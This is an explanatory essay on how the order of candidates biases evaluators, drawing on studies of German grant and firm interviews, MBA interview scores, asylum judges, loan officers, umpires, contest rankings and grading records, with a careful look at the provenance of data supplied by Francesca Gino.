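At the firm, evaluators enter their scores after each interview or after the last one of the day, and nobody encourages them to reconsider those scores. That may be why the next candidate has so little influence on them.

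Revision could also make the autocorrelation misleading, because the second of two successive candidates might have changed the first one's result. But the next candidate affects a grant score no more than other members of the batch do, so the additional link between neighbours must come mainly from the earlier candidate's effect on the later one's result.

### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

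The effect is strongest early in a sequence. In the second and third grant interviews, a yes for the previous candidate lowers the next candidate's chance of a yes by about 10 percentage points. In the last three of the twelve interviews, the drop is about 3 points. At the firm, the drop shrinks from about 15 points in the second interview to 9 in the third. The firm's average effect is close to the effect in the first few grant interviews, so the difference in sequence length could explain most of the gap between the two organisations.

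Breaks between interviews also seem to weaken the effect. When at least an hour separates two grant interviews, the effect is about half as large, and it nearly disappears when they are a night apart. At the firm, the last candidate of one interview day has no detectable influence on the assessment of the first candidate of the next.

It is harder to say how much of this is due to the break itself. In the sample timetable that Radbruch and Schiprowski reproduce, only the gaps around lunch last an hour or more, and they come before the fifth and eleventh interviews. The shorter gaps include those before the second and third interviews, where the effect is strongest anyway. Between interviews, evaluators also watch a group discussion after lunch on Saturday and read the files of Sunday's candidates that evening. They may give less attention to the last person they interviewed because they have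 since thought about several others.

The previous candidate matters more when the two candidates have more in common. For the grant, Radbruch and Schiprowski count how many of four characteristics successive candidates share: gender, field of study, migration background and whether they are the first in their family to attend university. The autocorrelation is significantly stronger for pairs who share more of them. The firm's data include only gender and field of study, and the difference is in the same direction but less certain.

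The candidate two places earlier also affects this comparison. If the immediate predecessor resembles the current candidate more than that earlier candidate does, a yes for the predecessor lowers the current candidate's chance of a yes by about 8 percentage points. If the predecessor resembles her less, the drop is only about 2 points. Suppose Vera studies physics and follows a successful medical student. The medical student will harm her chances less if the candidate before that was also a physics student. The two economists would expect this pattern if evaluators judge each candidate against the earlier ones that come to mind most easily.

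The contrast effect is larger when consecutive candidates differ more in quality. Among grant candidates whose measured quality was close to their predecessor's, a predecessor one standard deviation better lowered the chance of a yes by 1.2 percentage points. When the gap was at or above the median, the drop was 3 points. At the firm, the drops were 1.6 and 6.7 points, although the first could be due to chance.

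If assimilation occurred at small gaps in quality, a fairly good applicant would score higher after a slightly better one. Neither organisation shows this positive effect among candidates close in quality, so the data give no reason to expect such an applicant to benefit from a strong predecessor. The evidence is not decisive, because the third-party assessment is imprecise and many pairs that look close must really be far apart. Those pairs could hide a small assimilation effect between candidates who truly are close.

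Experience from earlier workshops or interview days does not seem to make evaluators less susceptible to the previous candidate's effect. The autocorrelation is about the same for people at their first grant workshop as for those who had attended three or more, and the firm's data show no benefit from experience either. These results count against some earlier research suggesting that experienced assessors resist contrast. Having seen eight or nine candidates in the current workshop apparently steadies an evaluator's standard more than having seen many over the years. The quality of the candidates an evaluator saw in the previous year does not affect current scores either.

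The evidence on training is less precise. About half of the grant evaluators had taken a two-day interviewing course, and the estimated effect is almost the same with and without it. But the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the course could have halved the effect. Evaluators who took the course may also have differed from the others in other ways. At the firm, where everyone has had training, managers showed a somewhat stronger effect than their colleagues, though this difference could be due to chance.

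### Noisy measures and selective pools

The third-party assessment measures quality only roughly, since evaluators disagree and see different conversations with the same person. Its correlation with an evaluator's own score is 0.36 for the grant and 0.25 for the firm. Any random error in the measure of the previous candidate's quality will usually make that candidate's estimated influence too small. The estimated effect of the current candidate's own quality shrinks too, so the ratio between the two is more trustworthy than either estimate alone.

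Radbruch and Schiprowski test this with instrumental variables, using one evaluator's rating to remove the random error from another's. The estimated effects of the previous candidate's quality and the candidate's own quality both become several times larger. The previous candidate's quality then counts 28% as much as the candidate's own for the grant, up from 26%, and 60% as much for the firm, up from 50%.

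In another check, they predict each candidate's score from school grades and other characteristics known before the interviews, so no interviewer could have distorted the measure. The ratios are then 18% and 41%. The previous candidate's effect still appears, although grades and background predict interview scores poorly.

If the candidate's own quality is measured with error, the built-in negative correlation between neighbours could also be mistaken for contrast. But that correlation is only about −0.02 in a workshop of 48 people, and it applies equally to the previous and the next candidate, so it cannot explain why the previous candidate matters three times as much as the next.

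The study cannot fully separate how evaluators judge from how they interview. In the video experiments, every judge saw the same performance, but a real interviewer who has just met a brilliant candidate may ask the next one harder questions or show less interest. The next candidate might then do worse, which would be as unfair to them as a biased rating. Other evaluators' ratings cannot be used to detect this, because they come from different conversations. The firm's standardised interviews give interviewers less scope to do this than the grant's, and the contrast effect appears at the firm too.

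Both organisations had already rejected most weak applicants, so the evaluators saw a fairly narrow range of quality. The results are therefore a better guide to ordinary final-round interviews than experiments with scripted extremes are. The narrow range also helps explain why the effects are smaller. In the experiments with doctors, strong and weak predecessors typically moved a score by 0.6 standard deviations. In the grant interviews, having a predecessor one standard deviation above average rather than one standard deviation below moved the score by about 0.18 standard deviations, using the uncorrected measure.

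An effect of this size might also have gone undetected in the Keele medical examination, which showed no contrast. The preceding students' scores there differed by 6.7 points, or about 1.8 standard deviations, between the strong and weak conditions. If the student immediately before had the same influence as in the grant interviews, the scores that followed would have moved by roughly 0.6 points, and the Keele data could not rule out an effect of up to 0.8 points.

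The effect in a broader pool of applicants is less clear. Larger gaps between neighbours should produce more contrast, but evaluators would also reject many of the applicants regardless of order. Scores might therefore change more than they do here, but fewer decisions might change.

Both organisations are German and choose among highly educated young people, but their interviews differ a good deal. One uses volunteers who interview every year or two and choose their own questions, while the other uses trained staff who follow a standard procedure. The effect appears in both, so it is unlikely to be a peculiarity of one organisation. However, every interview in the data has a single evaluator, so the results may not carry over to panels, whose members could remind one another of earlier candidates. The code is public, but other researchers cannot reanalyse the interviews because the two organisations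 own the data.

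## Keeping each day's scores in balance and expecting reversals

In the German grant interviews, strong candidates lowered the scores of almost everyone in the same evaluator's batch, as well as the score of the person who came next. An evaluator can produce this pattern without comparing applicants if they expect a fixed number of high scores, or expect good applicants to turn up at a fixed rate, and apply that expectation to too few people.

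In narrow bracketing, an interviewer wants the scores she has given today to look normal for the whole pool. In the gambler's fallacy, she expects the next applicant to be weak because the last few were strong, much as a roulette player bets on black because red has come up four times. Both habits are related to what the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1971 as belief in the law of small numbers, the expectation that even a short sequence will look like the population it comes from.

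### Three recommendations in a row

Suppose an interviewer sees six applicants a day and expects to recommend half of this year's applicants. Strong and weak applicants are equally common and arrive in random order. Today she has recommended the first three, who all deserved it, and Vera is fourth.

If the interviewer brackets narrowly, she thinks she should make three recommendations on a normal day, and she has already made them. She may see that Vera is as good as the others and still turn her down, or demand more of her than she demanded of applicants an hour earlier. Her mistake is to still expect a total of three. On average, half of the three remaining applicants should be strong, so she should now expect to make 4.5 recommendations today. Even before the first interview, there was only a 31% chance that exactly three of the six would deserve one. If she insisted on three a day, she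 would make at least one wrong decision on about seven days in ten.

*Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) uses Matthew Rabin's model of the fallacy, in which people imagine that cases are drawn from a small urn and not put back. Suppose the interviewer's imaginary urn starts with five strong and five weak applicants. After three strong ones, two of the remaining seven are strong, so she gives Vera a 29% chance of being strong before meeting her, although the true chance is still 50%.

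Vera then gives a fairly good interview, of a kind that strong applicants give twice as often as weak ones, which doubles the odds that she is strong. An interviewer who started from 50% would put the chance at 67%, but this one started from 29% and reaches only 44%. If the interviewer recommends only applicants who are more likely to be strong than weak, she turns Vera down, even though she found the same answers just as convincing. If Vera had given an interview of a kind ten times as common among strong applicants, the interviewer would have reached 80% and recommended her anyway. The fallacy therefore does most harm to applicants whose interviews leave some doubt.

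### Nine thousand business-school interviews

Simonsohn and Gino (2013), in *Daily Horizons*, looked for narrow bracketing in interviews with MBA applicants at an American business school with which neither was affiliated. They had records of 14,065 interviews between 2000 and 2009. After they removed faulty records and interviews conducted by alumni, 9,323 interviews by 31 interviewers remained. The interviewers saw about 4.5 applicants each day they worked. They gave every applicant an overall score from 1 to 5, which averaged 2.8, and five sub-scores for communication, drive, teamwork, accomplishments and interest in the school.

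Simonsohn and Gino wanted experienced interviewers because a beginner can have good reasons to become stricter after giving three high scores. She might conclude that the pool is strong or that she is scoring too generously. An interviewer who has seen hundreds of applicants should learn little from three more.

They used a regression to predict each score, starting with the day's third interview, from the average score the same interviewer had given earlier that day. When that average was one point higher, the next score was about 0.1 points lower, after controlling for differences between interviewers, months and applicants' backgrounds. The drop shrank only slightly, to 0.088 points, when they also controlled for the written application's score, which should capture much of an applicant's quality.

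When the average of the earlier scores was one standard deviation (0.75 points) higher, it lowered the next score by about 0.075 points, the same average loss as if one applicant in thirteen dropped a whole point. Simonsohn and Gino equate this loss to 30 points on the GMAT, the standard business-school entrance test, or to 23 months of work experience. The GMAT comparison comes from a regression that leaves out the score for the written application, which tends to be higher when the GMAT is higher. With the written application score held constant, their coefficients imply that an applicant would need over 80 more GMAT points to make up the loss.

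Starting the analysis with the third interview makes the effect look somewhat larger. When every interview that followed another is included, the estimates range from 0.057 to 0.089 and remain statistically significant. Of the 18 interviewers with enough interviews for a separate analysis, 17 gave lower scores after a high average, and for eight of them the relation was significant on its own. The effect was about twice as large after a series of identical scores as after mixed ones, though this difference could be due to chance.

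A schedule in which weaker applicants tended to follow stronger ones would produce the same result. To test this, Simonsohn and Gino replaced the interview score in their regression with the applicant's GMAT score and then with months of work experience. These are placebo tests, because neither measure should depend on what the interviewer did earlier in the day. If differences in the ability the GMAT measures explained the result, GMAT scores would have to fall by about 40 points for every extra point in the earlier average. The estimate was a rise of less than 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Work experience did not fall either. The schedule could still have been uneven in some quality that neither measure reflects, but whoever drew it up could hardly have known who would interview well.

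A referee pointed out that earlier scores can negatively predict later ones through arithmetic alone, as in Nickell bias. To test this, Simonsohn and Gino shuffled each interviewer's interviews across days 100 times and repeated the analysis. The average estimate in the shuffled data was −0.002, so arithmetic explains almost none of the effect.

Earlier scores had more influence as the day went on. A one-point higher average of earlier scores lowered the next score by 0.03 points in the second interview, 0.08 in the third and 0.10 in the fourth. Counted from the end of the day, the drop was 0.02 with two interviews left, 0.06 with one left and 0.10 in the last. Simonsohn and Gino had predicted this growth because an unbalanced day becomes harder to ignore as it runs out. A simpler possibility is that interviewers kept a running total and reacted about equally to each surplus point all day.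 An average that is one point too high amounts to one surplus point after one interview, two after two and three after three. Dividing the drops in the second, third and fourth interviews by the number of earlier interviews gives 0.03, 0.04 and 0.03 per surplus point. These estimates for single interviews are rough, but they fit the simpler explanation.

The sub-scores were meant to separate balancing from contrast. An interviewer who has just met an eloquent applicant should find the next one's speech clumsier, so contrast should affect the communication score at least as much as the overall score. Few interviewers would try to balance communication scores, or even remember them. A one-point higher average communication score lowered the next one by only 0.009 points. The other four estimates ranged from a drop of 0.052 to a rise of 0.025, and none was significant.

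This is weaker evidence against contrast than it looks. Simonsohn and Gino averaged the five sub-scores into one and estimated a drop of 0.051, more than half the drop in the overall score. The estimate was not statistically significant, but its margin of error is about 0.08 either way, so the true drop could be as large as the one in the overall score. A referee also suggested that specific questions leave less room for bias than a general verdict. Simonsohn and Gino replied that their sub-scores seemed about as ambiguous as the traits in earlier laboratory studies, but they had no data on how ambiguous the interviewers found them.

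The analysis also cannot separate the effect of the previous applicant from that of applicants seen earlier in the day, because it combines all earlier scores in one average. The interviewer's own scores are still the right ones to average when testing for balancing, because those are the scores she would be trying to balance.

Simonsohn and Gino offer three reasons why interviewers might balance a day's scores. They may expect a weaker applicant after several strong ones, which is the gambler's fallacy. They may find it easier to meet a yearly target by applying it to each day. Or they may know that five high scores in a day are not unusual but worry that their superiors would think they are. The interview records are not enough to tell these motives apart.

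### Where the interview data came from

Simonsohn got the MBA files through Francesca Gino, then a professor at Harvard Business School. They need checking because Harvard later found that she had committed research misconduct in other work. Simonsohn was one of her accusers. In 2021, he and Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons, who run the blog Data Colada with him, gave Harvard a report on four of her studies (*Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, 2023). A Harvard committee then examined five allegations. Amabile, Kaplan and Cole (2023) concluded in *Final Report of Investigation Committee Concerning Allegations against Professor Francesca Gino* that she had committed misconduct "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in all five, though the committee was divided on one.

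Gino denies this. She sued Harvard in 2023, and the university revoked her tenure in May 2025 (GBH News, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025). In November 2026 a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of her claims but stressed that he was not deciding whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*, 2026). Later that month she asked him to reconsider her claim for breach of contract. The court has not entered a final judgment, and Harvard's defamation claim against her is still pending (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*, 2026).

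The 2013 MBA study was not among the papers in the Harvard case, which date from 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020. But findings of misconduct in several papers cast doubt on any data Gino supplied. Six of her co-authors, including Simonsohn, set up a website where her collaborators could report where their data came from. Bazerman, Minson and colleagues call this a professional and moral obligation in *About 'Many Co-Authors'*.

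In his statement on Many Co-Authors, dated 4 September 2023, Simonsohn says he believes that nobody tampered with the MBA data and that he has no current plans to retract the article. He still had the ten files Gino had emailed him. Nine had identical creation and last-edit times, and the tenth was last edited 14 minutes after it was created. He also examined the row order in one file and found the rows still in the order they were first entered. The files contain thousands of records with names, test scores and interview times, and web searches confirmed that many of the people named had attended the school.

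These checks make it unlikely that someone invented the applicants or changed the files after creating them, but they do not show that the scores are the ones the interviewers gave. Someone could have altered the scores elsewhere and then pasted them into a new file, which would leave the timestamps and row order looking normal. Only the school's records could settle this, and its admissions office told Simonsohn that it had changed systems and could no longer access them. The former employee who had given Gino the data did not answer his message. Simonsohn thought it would have been "difficult, but far from impossible" to fake the effect, because it depends on how each score relates to others from the same day.

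Simonsohn had a stake in his own article, but he had also publicly accused his co-author of fraud and had little reason to protect her. He planned to look more closely later in 2023. The statement on Many Co-Authors was unchanged in July 2026, and the data are still not public. The journal's page for *Daily Horizons* had no retraction notice in May 2026. The result may well be genuine, but nobody has verified it against the original records, so the case for balancing should not rest on it alone. The batch effect in the German grant interviews does not depend on Gino's files.

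### Asylum judges, loan officers and umpires

Chen and colleagues studied yes-or-no decisions by American immigration judges, Indian loan officers and baseball umpires. The immigration judges decided whether to grant asylum. Each court assigns its cases to judges at random, and the judges generally take them in the order of filing. The loan officers assessed real past loan applications in an experiment by Cole, Kanz and Klapper, six per session and in random order. When a batter does not swing, the umpire must call the pitch a strike if it passed through a defined zone and a ball if it did not. Pitchers do not throw at random, but cameras record where each pitch went, so the researchers could compare calls on pitches in the same place.

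| | Asylum judges | Loan officers on flat pay | Umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a yes | Asylum granted | Loan approved | Strike called |
| Share of yes decisions | 29% | 81% | 30% |
| Drop in the chance of a yes after a yes, in percentage points | 0.5 | 8 | 0.9 |
| The same drop in a narrower group | 3.3 | 23 | 1.5 |

For the judges, the narrower group leaves out those who almost always grant or almost always refuse asylum to people of the applicant's nationality. It also includes only pairs of cases heard on the same day that reached the court in the same way, either at the applicant's own request or after the government had begun deportation. For the loan officers, it includes only those who approved between 30% and 70% of loans in their other sessions. For the umpires, it includes only consecutive calls with no swing in between.

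Fewer decisions change than these drops might suggest. If *a* is the overall share of yeses and *b* is the drop in that share after a yes, the share of decisions that change is 2*b* × *a*(1 − *a*). Chen and colleagues estimate it at 1.6% for the narrower group of asylum cases and 9% for the narrower group of loan officers on flat pay.

Longer runs had a larger effect. In Rabin's model, the imaginary urn is refilled after every third case, and Chen and colleagues assume that people do not know how many cases have been drawn since the last refill. The latest case is more likely than the one before it to have come from the current urn, so it affects people's expectations of the next case more. The table compares the resulting expectations, for an urn of six cases, half of them good, with the judges' actual behaviour.

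| Last two decisions, earlier one first | Expected chance that the next case is good | Judges' chance of granting asylum, compared with after two refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 38% | −5.5 points |
| No, yes | 47% | −3.7 points |
| Yes, no | 53% | −0.8 points |
| No, no | 62% | – |

The judges' decisions and the umpires' calls follow the order that the model predicts, though for the judges the gap between the first two rows could be due to chance. The loan officers' decisions fit the model less well. Two approvals in a row lowered the next loan's chance of approval by 7.5 percentage points compared with two rejections, but an approval followed by a rejection lowered it by more than a rejection followed by an approval. Among officers with moderate approval rates, the difference between those two mixed sequences was small and could easily be due to chance.

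Experience seemed to weaken the effect among asylum judges. Judges with fewer than eight years on the bench were 4.8 points less likely to grant asylum after granting it in the previous case, compared with about 1.6 points for those with more experience. The link also weakened for the same judges as they gained experience, so the difference is not just that more consistent judges stay in the job longer. In the German interviews, experience made no clear difference. Chen and colleagues point out that experienced judges may expect reversals as much as anyone else but learn more from the case in front of them, or think they do. They would then rely less on their expectations, like the interviewer who hears an outstanding answer from Vera. Among umpires, the effect was ten to fifteen times larger for pitches near the edge of the zone, where the evidence is less clear, than for obvious ones.

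The experiment tested the role of incentives by assigning loan officers to one of three pay schemes. Under flat pay, officers earned 20 rupees for every approval, whether or not the borrower had repaid. Under a stronger scheme, they earned 20 rupees for approving a good loan, 10 for any rejection and nothing for approving a bad loan. Under the strongest, they earned 50 rupees for approving a good loan and lost 100 for approving a bad one. The drop of 8 points under flat pay almost disappeared under the other two schemes. Among officers with moderate approval rates, it shrank from 23 points to about 5. Officers who spent longer on a file were also less influenced by their previous decision.

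### Why contrast remains possible

Chen and colleagues think the gambler's fallacy fits their results best, but they could not fully exclude contrast. The two differ mainly in timing. After a strong applicant, someone who commits the gambler's fallacy lowers her expectations before seeing the next one, while someone influenced by contrast finds the next one disappointing once she has seen it. Both produce the same record of decisions. The fallacy could even cause contrast, if an evaluator who expects a weak applicant then perceives one.

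The researchers tried to separate contrast effects from the gambler's fallacy by testing whether the quality of the previous case still mattered once they held the previous decision constant. Under contrast, an outstanding applicant should hurt the next applicant's chances more than one who only just got a yes. Among the judges and loan officers, the quality of the previous case had no reliable influence beyond the decision itself, which favours the simple version of the gambler's fallacy. However, the measures of quality were imprecise, and the decision may have better reflected how good the case had seemed. A clear effect of quality would not have settled the matter either, because people may expect a reversal more strongly when they are sure the last case was good. Umpires were slightly more likely to call a ball after an obvious strike than after a less obvious one, which both explanations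 can account for.

The umpires' results are evidence against another explanation, that umpires make up for a doubtful call by favouring the other side on the next pitch. Umpires made the opposite call on the next pitch more often after correct calls than after mistaken ones.

### Real and imagined quotas

Holding back after several recommendations is a mistake only if there is no real limit on their number. Suppose the school had told Vera's interviewer to recommend exactly three of the day's six applicants. Each strong applicant in the morning would then rightly lower Vera's chances. The order of the interviews would not matter if the interviewer could wait until the evening and choose the best three, but if she had to decide after each interview, she would be right to become choosier as her recommendations ran out.

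Applicants to a business school compete for a limited number of places with everyone who applies that year. The MBA records contain roughly 1,500 interviews a year. One more strong applicant displaces the weakest person the school would otherwise have admitted, and that person almost certainly had an interview on another day. Simonsohn and Gino accept that an applicant's merit may partly depend on the year's pool, but it should not depend on the few people interviewed on the same day. The interviewer who stops at three recommendations is treating a yearly limit as a daily one. If she stops there because her superiors would question a day with five, the daily limit is partly real for her, but it is no fairer to Vera.

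None of the professionals that Chen and colleagues studied had an official quota. In the New York immigration court, two judges granted asylum in fewer than 10% of their cases while three others granted it in more than 80%, which would be hard to explain if the court enforced a common target. A judge could still have a private quota, but then she should respond to the number of her recent grants, regardless of their order. Judges and umpires still reacted to their latest decision when the number of recent yeses was held constant. The loan officers did not show this, perhaps because the sample of their decisions was too small to detect it.

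The loan experiment also had a hidden quota. Its designers tried to give every session four good loans and two bad ones, and about 85% of sessions had that mix. In such a session, the chance that the next loan is good is 60% after a good one and 80% after a bad one, so an officer would have been right to expect reversals. The officers could not have known this in advance, since the organisers told them that the files came at random from a large pool. Chen and colleagues doubt that anyone worked it out, because the reversals were weakest when accuracy paid best, which is when officers who had noticed the pattern would have had the most reason to use it.

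## Being judged first, last or in the middle

An applicant's place in the sequence could affect the score even if the evaluator doesn't react to earlier applicants by balancing the day's scores or expecting a reversal. Vera might score higher in the sixth slot than in the first, whoever fills the other five, because the evaluator forgets early applicants, avoids extreme scores out of caution until she knows how good people are, or tires and changes her standards. Forgetting and caution mostly affect how widely scores spread, while fatigue moves everyone's score in the same direction. A study that compares only the average score at each place can therefore detect fatigue and miss caution completely.

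### Memory, calibration and fatigue

Memory matters most when evaluators wait until the end to give their scores. An evaluator who can barely remember the first of ten applicants has little reason to give that person a very high or very low score, so coming first hurts strong applicants and helps weak ones. Memory could also favour applicants at both ends of the sequence, because people recall the first and last items in a series best. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) cites research in which judges gave better grades to the performances they remembered better.

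Evaluators who score each applicant straight away face a different problem, which Unkelbach and Memmert (2014) call calibration in *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*. The evaluators have to learn, while scoring, what quality each point on the scale should stand for. If a professor gives the first student of the day an A and the next student is much better, she has no higher grade to give. If she fails the first student, she has to fail everyone else who does equally badly, or contradict herself. A grade of B, C or D leaves room on both sides, so she has a reason to avoid the extremes until she knows the range. As a result, good students who perform early get too little credit, and poor students who perform early get too much.

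Unkelbach and Memmert expect this caution to be greatest when quality is hard to judge, the series is long and a lot depends on the result. They are less sure how experience affects it, because an expert knows better what a good performance looks like but may also worry more about being inconsistent.

A test of the account used videos of real oral examinations. Students and professors graded six examinations in a row, and the same performance appeared either first or fifth. Good performances received an A 11.5% of the time when they appeared fifth and never when they appeared first. Poor ones received an F 30.6% of the time when they appeared fifth and 22.4% when they appeared first. Professors showed the same pattern as students, though only 16 professors took part.

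A performance judged fifth follows four others, so contrast with them could have contributed to these results. To rule this out, Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach (2012), in *Extreme judgments depend on the expectation of following judgments*, had 41 people judge a single gymnastics performance. About half of them expected to judge seven more. Of those who expected only one performance, 57% called it "good" or "bad" rather than "average", compared with 25% of those who expected a series. Nobody had seen an earlier performance, so only the expectation of later ones could have caused the difference.

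With groups this small, the margin of error is nearly as large as the difference itself. The difference may also reflect how people understood "good" rather than bias. Someone who expects eight gymnasts may take it to mean good among the eight, and cannot yet know whether this one is. Even so, the result is hard to explain with the main rival theory, in which judges rank each performance against a sample of others they remember. At the start, that sample comes from long-term memory and includes the best and worst they have ever seen, so the day's first performance looks ordinary. Later, it comes from the day itself and covers a narrower range. This theory also predicts cautious scores at the start, but it gives no obvious reason why the number of performances still to come should matter.

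Fatigue is the first explanation people give, and the vaguest, because a tired interviewer might either accept applicants to avoid an argument or reject them to avoid thinking. In *Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects*, Plonsky, Chen and colleagues point out that position also affects decisions in settings where fatigue is unlikely. They suggest that decision-makers may instead be trying to be consistent, or to appear consistent, which is close to the motive in the calibration account.

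### A score that reflects rank so far

Wang and Pananjady turn the cautious start into a formula. Their evaluator can tell which of two applicants is better but has no fixed standard, so she scores each applicant by rank among those she has seen so far. If the applicant in place *t* has rank *r* among the first *t*, counting from the weakest, then:

score = *r* / (*t* + 1) + random error

The first applicant ranks 1 out of 1 and so gets 1/2, however good or bad they are. The second gets 2/3 if better than the first and 1/3 if worse. Suppose five applicants arrive in the order below, with Vera, the second-weakest, arriving last. The final column shows the scores the evaluator would give if she ranked all five before scoring anyone.

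| Place | True rank (1 is weakest) | Rank so far | Score | Score if she had seen all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 of 3 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 of 4 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 5 (Vera) | 2 | 2 of 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Vera's score is exactly right, but she finishes behind the weakest applicant, who was reviewed first and got the score the evaluator would give someone they knew nothing about. Wang and Pananjady prove that when four or more applicants are scored this way, some review order will rank at least one pair the wrong way round. Under their formula, this never happens to two applicants reviewed one after the other, because the evaluator has just compared them.

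If the order is random and the evaluator knows only how the applicants so far compare, *r*/(*t* + 1) is the estimate of an applicant's final standing with the smallest expected squared error, so she is not making a mistake by using it. Unkelbach and Memmert's professor may hold back the A even after recognising an outstanding student immediately, whereas this evaluator holds back because she doesn't yet know where the applicant will finally stand.

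If applicants are reviewed in random order, the formula gives the same average score at every place, so a researcher who plotted average scores against place would see a flat line. The applicant in place *t* is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to *t*, which makes the average rank (*t* + 1)/2 and the average score 1/2. But the best of the five applicants would still score 0.50 in first place and 0.83 in last. The spread of scores also changes with place. The standard deviation is zero in first place, 0.17 in second and 0.24 in fifth, and it approaches 0.29 in a very long sequence. If the cut-off were 0.7, nobody in the first two places could pass.

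To see whether people behave like this, Wang and Pananjady showed online workers circles of different sizes and asked how large each one was compared with the whole set. In one experiment, 240 workers judged five circles, which appeared in every possible order. The largest circle scored higher the later it came, while the two smallest scored lower the later they came. The workers did not give every first circle the same score, so they must have already had some idea of what a large circle would be.

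Another experiment used the order in the table. At the end, 25 of the 50 workers correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had given scores that disagreed with this. When the first and last circles swapped places, so that the smallest came last, 49 of 50 workers scored the pair correctly.

Judging circles is very different from judging applicants, and the task required these workers to judge relative size. An interviewer who remembers 99 earlier applicants in effect starts at place 100, where one more person hardly changes the ranking. The formula also gives every earlier applicant the same weight, so it can't explain why the immediate predecessor mattered more than the others in the German interviews. The formula fits best when evaluators are new to the job or the applicant pool has changed since last year.

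### Contests, coursework and clinical examinations

The best-known evidence that going last helps comes from contests. In *Save the last dance for me*, Bruine de Bruin (2005) found that ratings in the Eurovision Song Contest rose with place in the running order, and did so similarly whether judges scored after each song or only at the end. Scores also rose with running order in the World and European figure skating championships, where judges scored after each performance. On the German version of the television show *Come Dine With Me*, five people take turns to host a dinner. Their days were assigned at random, but over 210 weeks the Monday host won much less often than the others.

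Later contestants may actually perform better, as at the Queen Elisabeth Competition. In a dinner-party contest, for example, a host who cooks on Friday has already eaten four rivals' dinners.

Grading order can't affect the quality of a student's essay, because the essay is finished before anyone grades it. In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Pei, Wang and Li used records from a large American university whose teachers grade in the online system Canvas. Work graded later received lower scores and less polite comments, and students complained about those grades more often.

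The order of grading was not random, and teachers may have left difficult or late work until the end. Pei and colleagues controlled for students' earlier grades and many other characteristics, but their most convincing evidence comes from alphabetical grading. Canvas lists students by surname unless the teacher changes the setting. When teachers graded in this order, students whose surnames begin with A were graded eighth on average, and those whose surnames begin with Z were graded fortieth. Students late in the alphabet scored lower on these assignments than on those graded in a more or less random order. When teachers graded from Z to A, students early in the alphabet were at a disadvantage instead. Differences between the students themselves are unlikely to explain this reversal.

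The effect is small. Adrien, in *Discovery*, reports that students with names early in the alphabet scored about 0.3 points out of 100 higher than they would have if graded in random order, and those with late names scored about 0.3 points lower. According to ScienceAlert's *Your initials could seriously impact the grade you receive for an assignment*, the bias was strongest in the humanities and social sciences, where there is more room for interpretation.

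Pei and colleagues take the complaints as a sign that teachers grade less accurately as they go on, but students with lower grades have more to complain about even if the grades are accurate. The measure of order is also a problem because it uses the last time a teacher changed a grade. If a student complains and the teacher changes the grade, the work moves towards the end of the queue, so a complaint can cause a late place as well as result from one. The comparison by surname does not have this second problem, and it also shows more complaints from students late in the alphabet.

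Clinical examinations are more like interviews, since an examiner watches one person after another and scores each immediately. In the Keele examination, where Yeates and colleagues found no contrast effect, different examiners scored the same videos at different points in the session. Videos averaged 19.9 points when they were among the first eight performances and 18.6 when they came later. This difference, about a third of a standard deviation, must come from the examiners, because the recorded performances were identical. Nearly a quarter of performances in the examination were close enough to the pass mark for 1.3 points to change the result.

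Yet when Yeates and colleagues analysed all the scores, including those of live students, they found a drop of only 0.06 points per place, which could be due to chance. The early and late videos were roughly eight places apart, so that slope implies a difference of about half a point. Given the margins of error, a decline of between half a point and one point would fit both results. Live students might also have improved slightly during the day, which would hide some of the examiners' growing severity.

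Other examinations do not show the same drift. Yeates and colleagues describe one in which scores rose by 0.88% per station, or nearly 9% over ten stations, and another in which they fell by 0.14% per station. In a third, only one of twelve stations showed any decline, and a single examiner may have caused it. *Order effects in high stakes undergraduate examinations*, an analysis of five years of results at a British medical school, found small effects whose direction differed between examinations. In some years, pass rates at several stations differed markedly between days, but the differences mostly cancelled out over the five years.

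The researchers who saw scores rise suggested that the examiners were tired, while Yeates and colleagues consider tiredness a possible reason for scores to fall. Because tiredness could explain either result, applicants can't use it to predict which slot would favour them. The Keele videos do show that examiners can become stricter within a single session, even with detailed scoring prompts in front of them.

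### How long interviewers take to decide

Frieder, Van Iddekinge and Raymark (2016), in *How quickly do interviewers reach decisions*, studied how long interviewers take to decide, which might explain a position effect. In the study, 166 interviewers met 691 applicants at a university careers centre and, after each half-hour interview, noted when they had made up their minds. Decisions took longer over the first few applicants, levelled off after about the fourth and then became quicker.

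Frieder and colleagues attribute this to mental load. The first applicant is easy to process because there is nobody to compare them with. Each further applicant gives interviewers more to remember, until they start to rely on shortcuts. Snap judgments were rare at any point. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Job Interviews, Earlier in the Day May Be Better* reports that interviewers decided within the first minute only about 5% of the time and were still undecided at the end of the interview over 20% of the time.

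News reports turned these timings into advice. HR Dive told readers that recruiters pay the most attention to the fourth candidate, who has about eight minutes to impress them, compared with five for the first. The underlying data are less exact than those figures. Quartz's *Here’s how quickly interviewers decide whether or not to hire you* explains that the interviewers chose from five broad intervals, such as "between the first and fifth minutes". The interviewers also reported the timings from memory.

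More importantly, taking longer to decide does not necessarily lead to a better score. An interviewer who takes eight minutes over the fourth applicant may spend the last three changing her mind from yes to no. Frieder and colleagues' finding about order concerns how long decisions took, and they could not tell whether slower decisions were more accurate. The finding also doesn't support the idea that earlier in the day is better, because an interviewer's first applicant may arrive at two in the afternoon.

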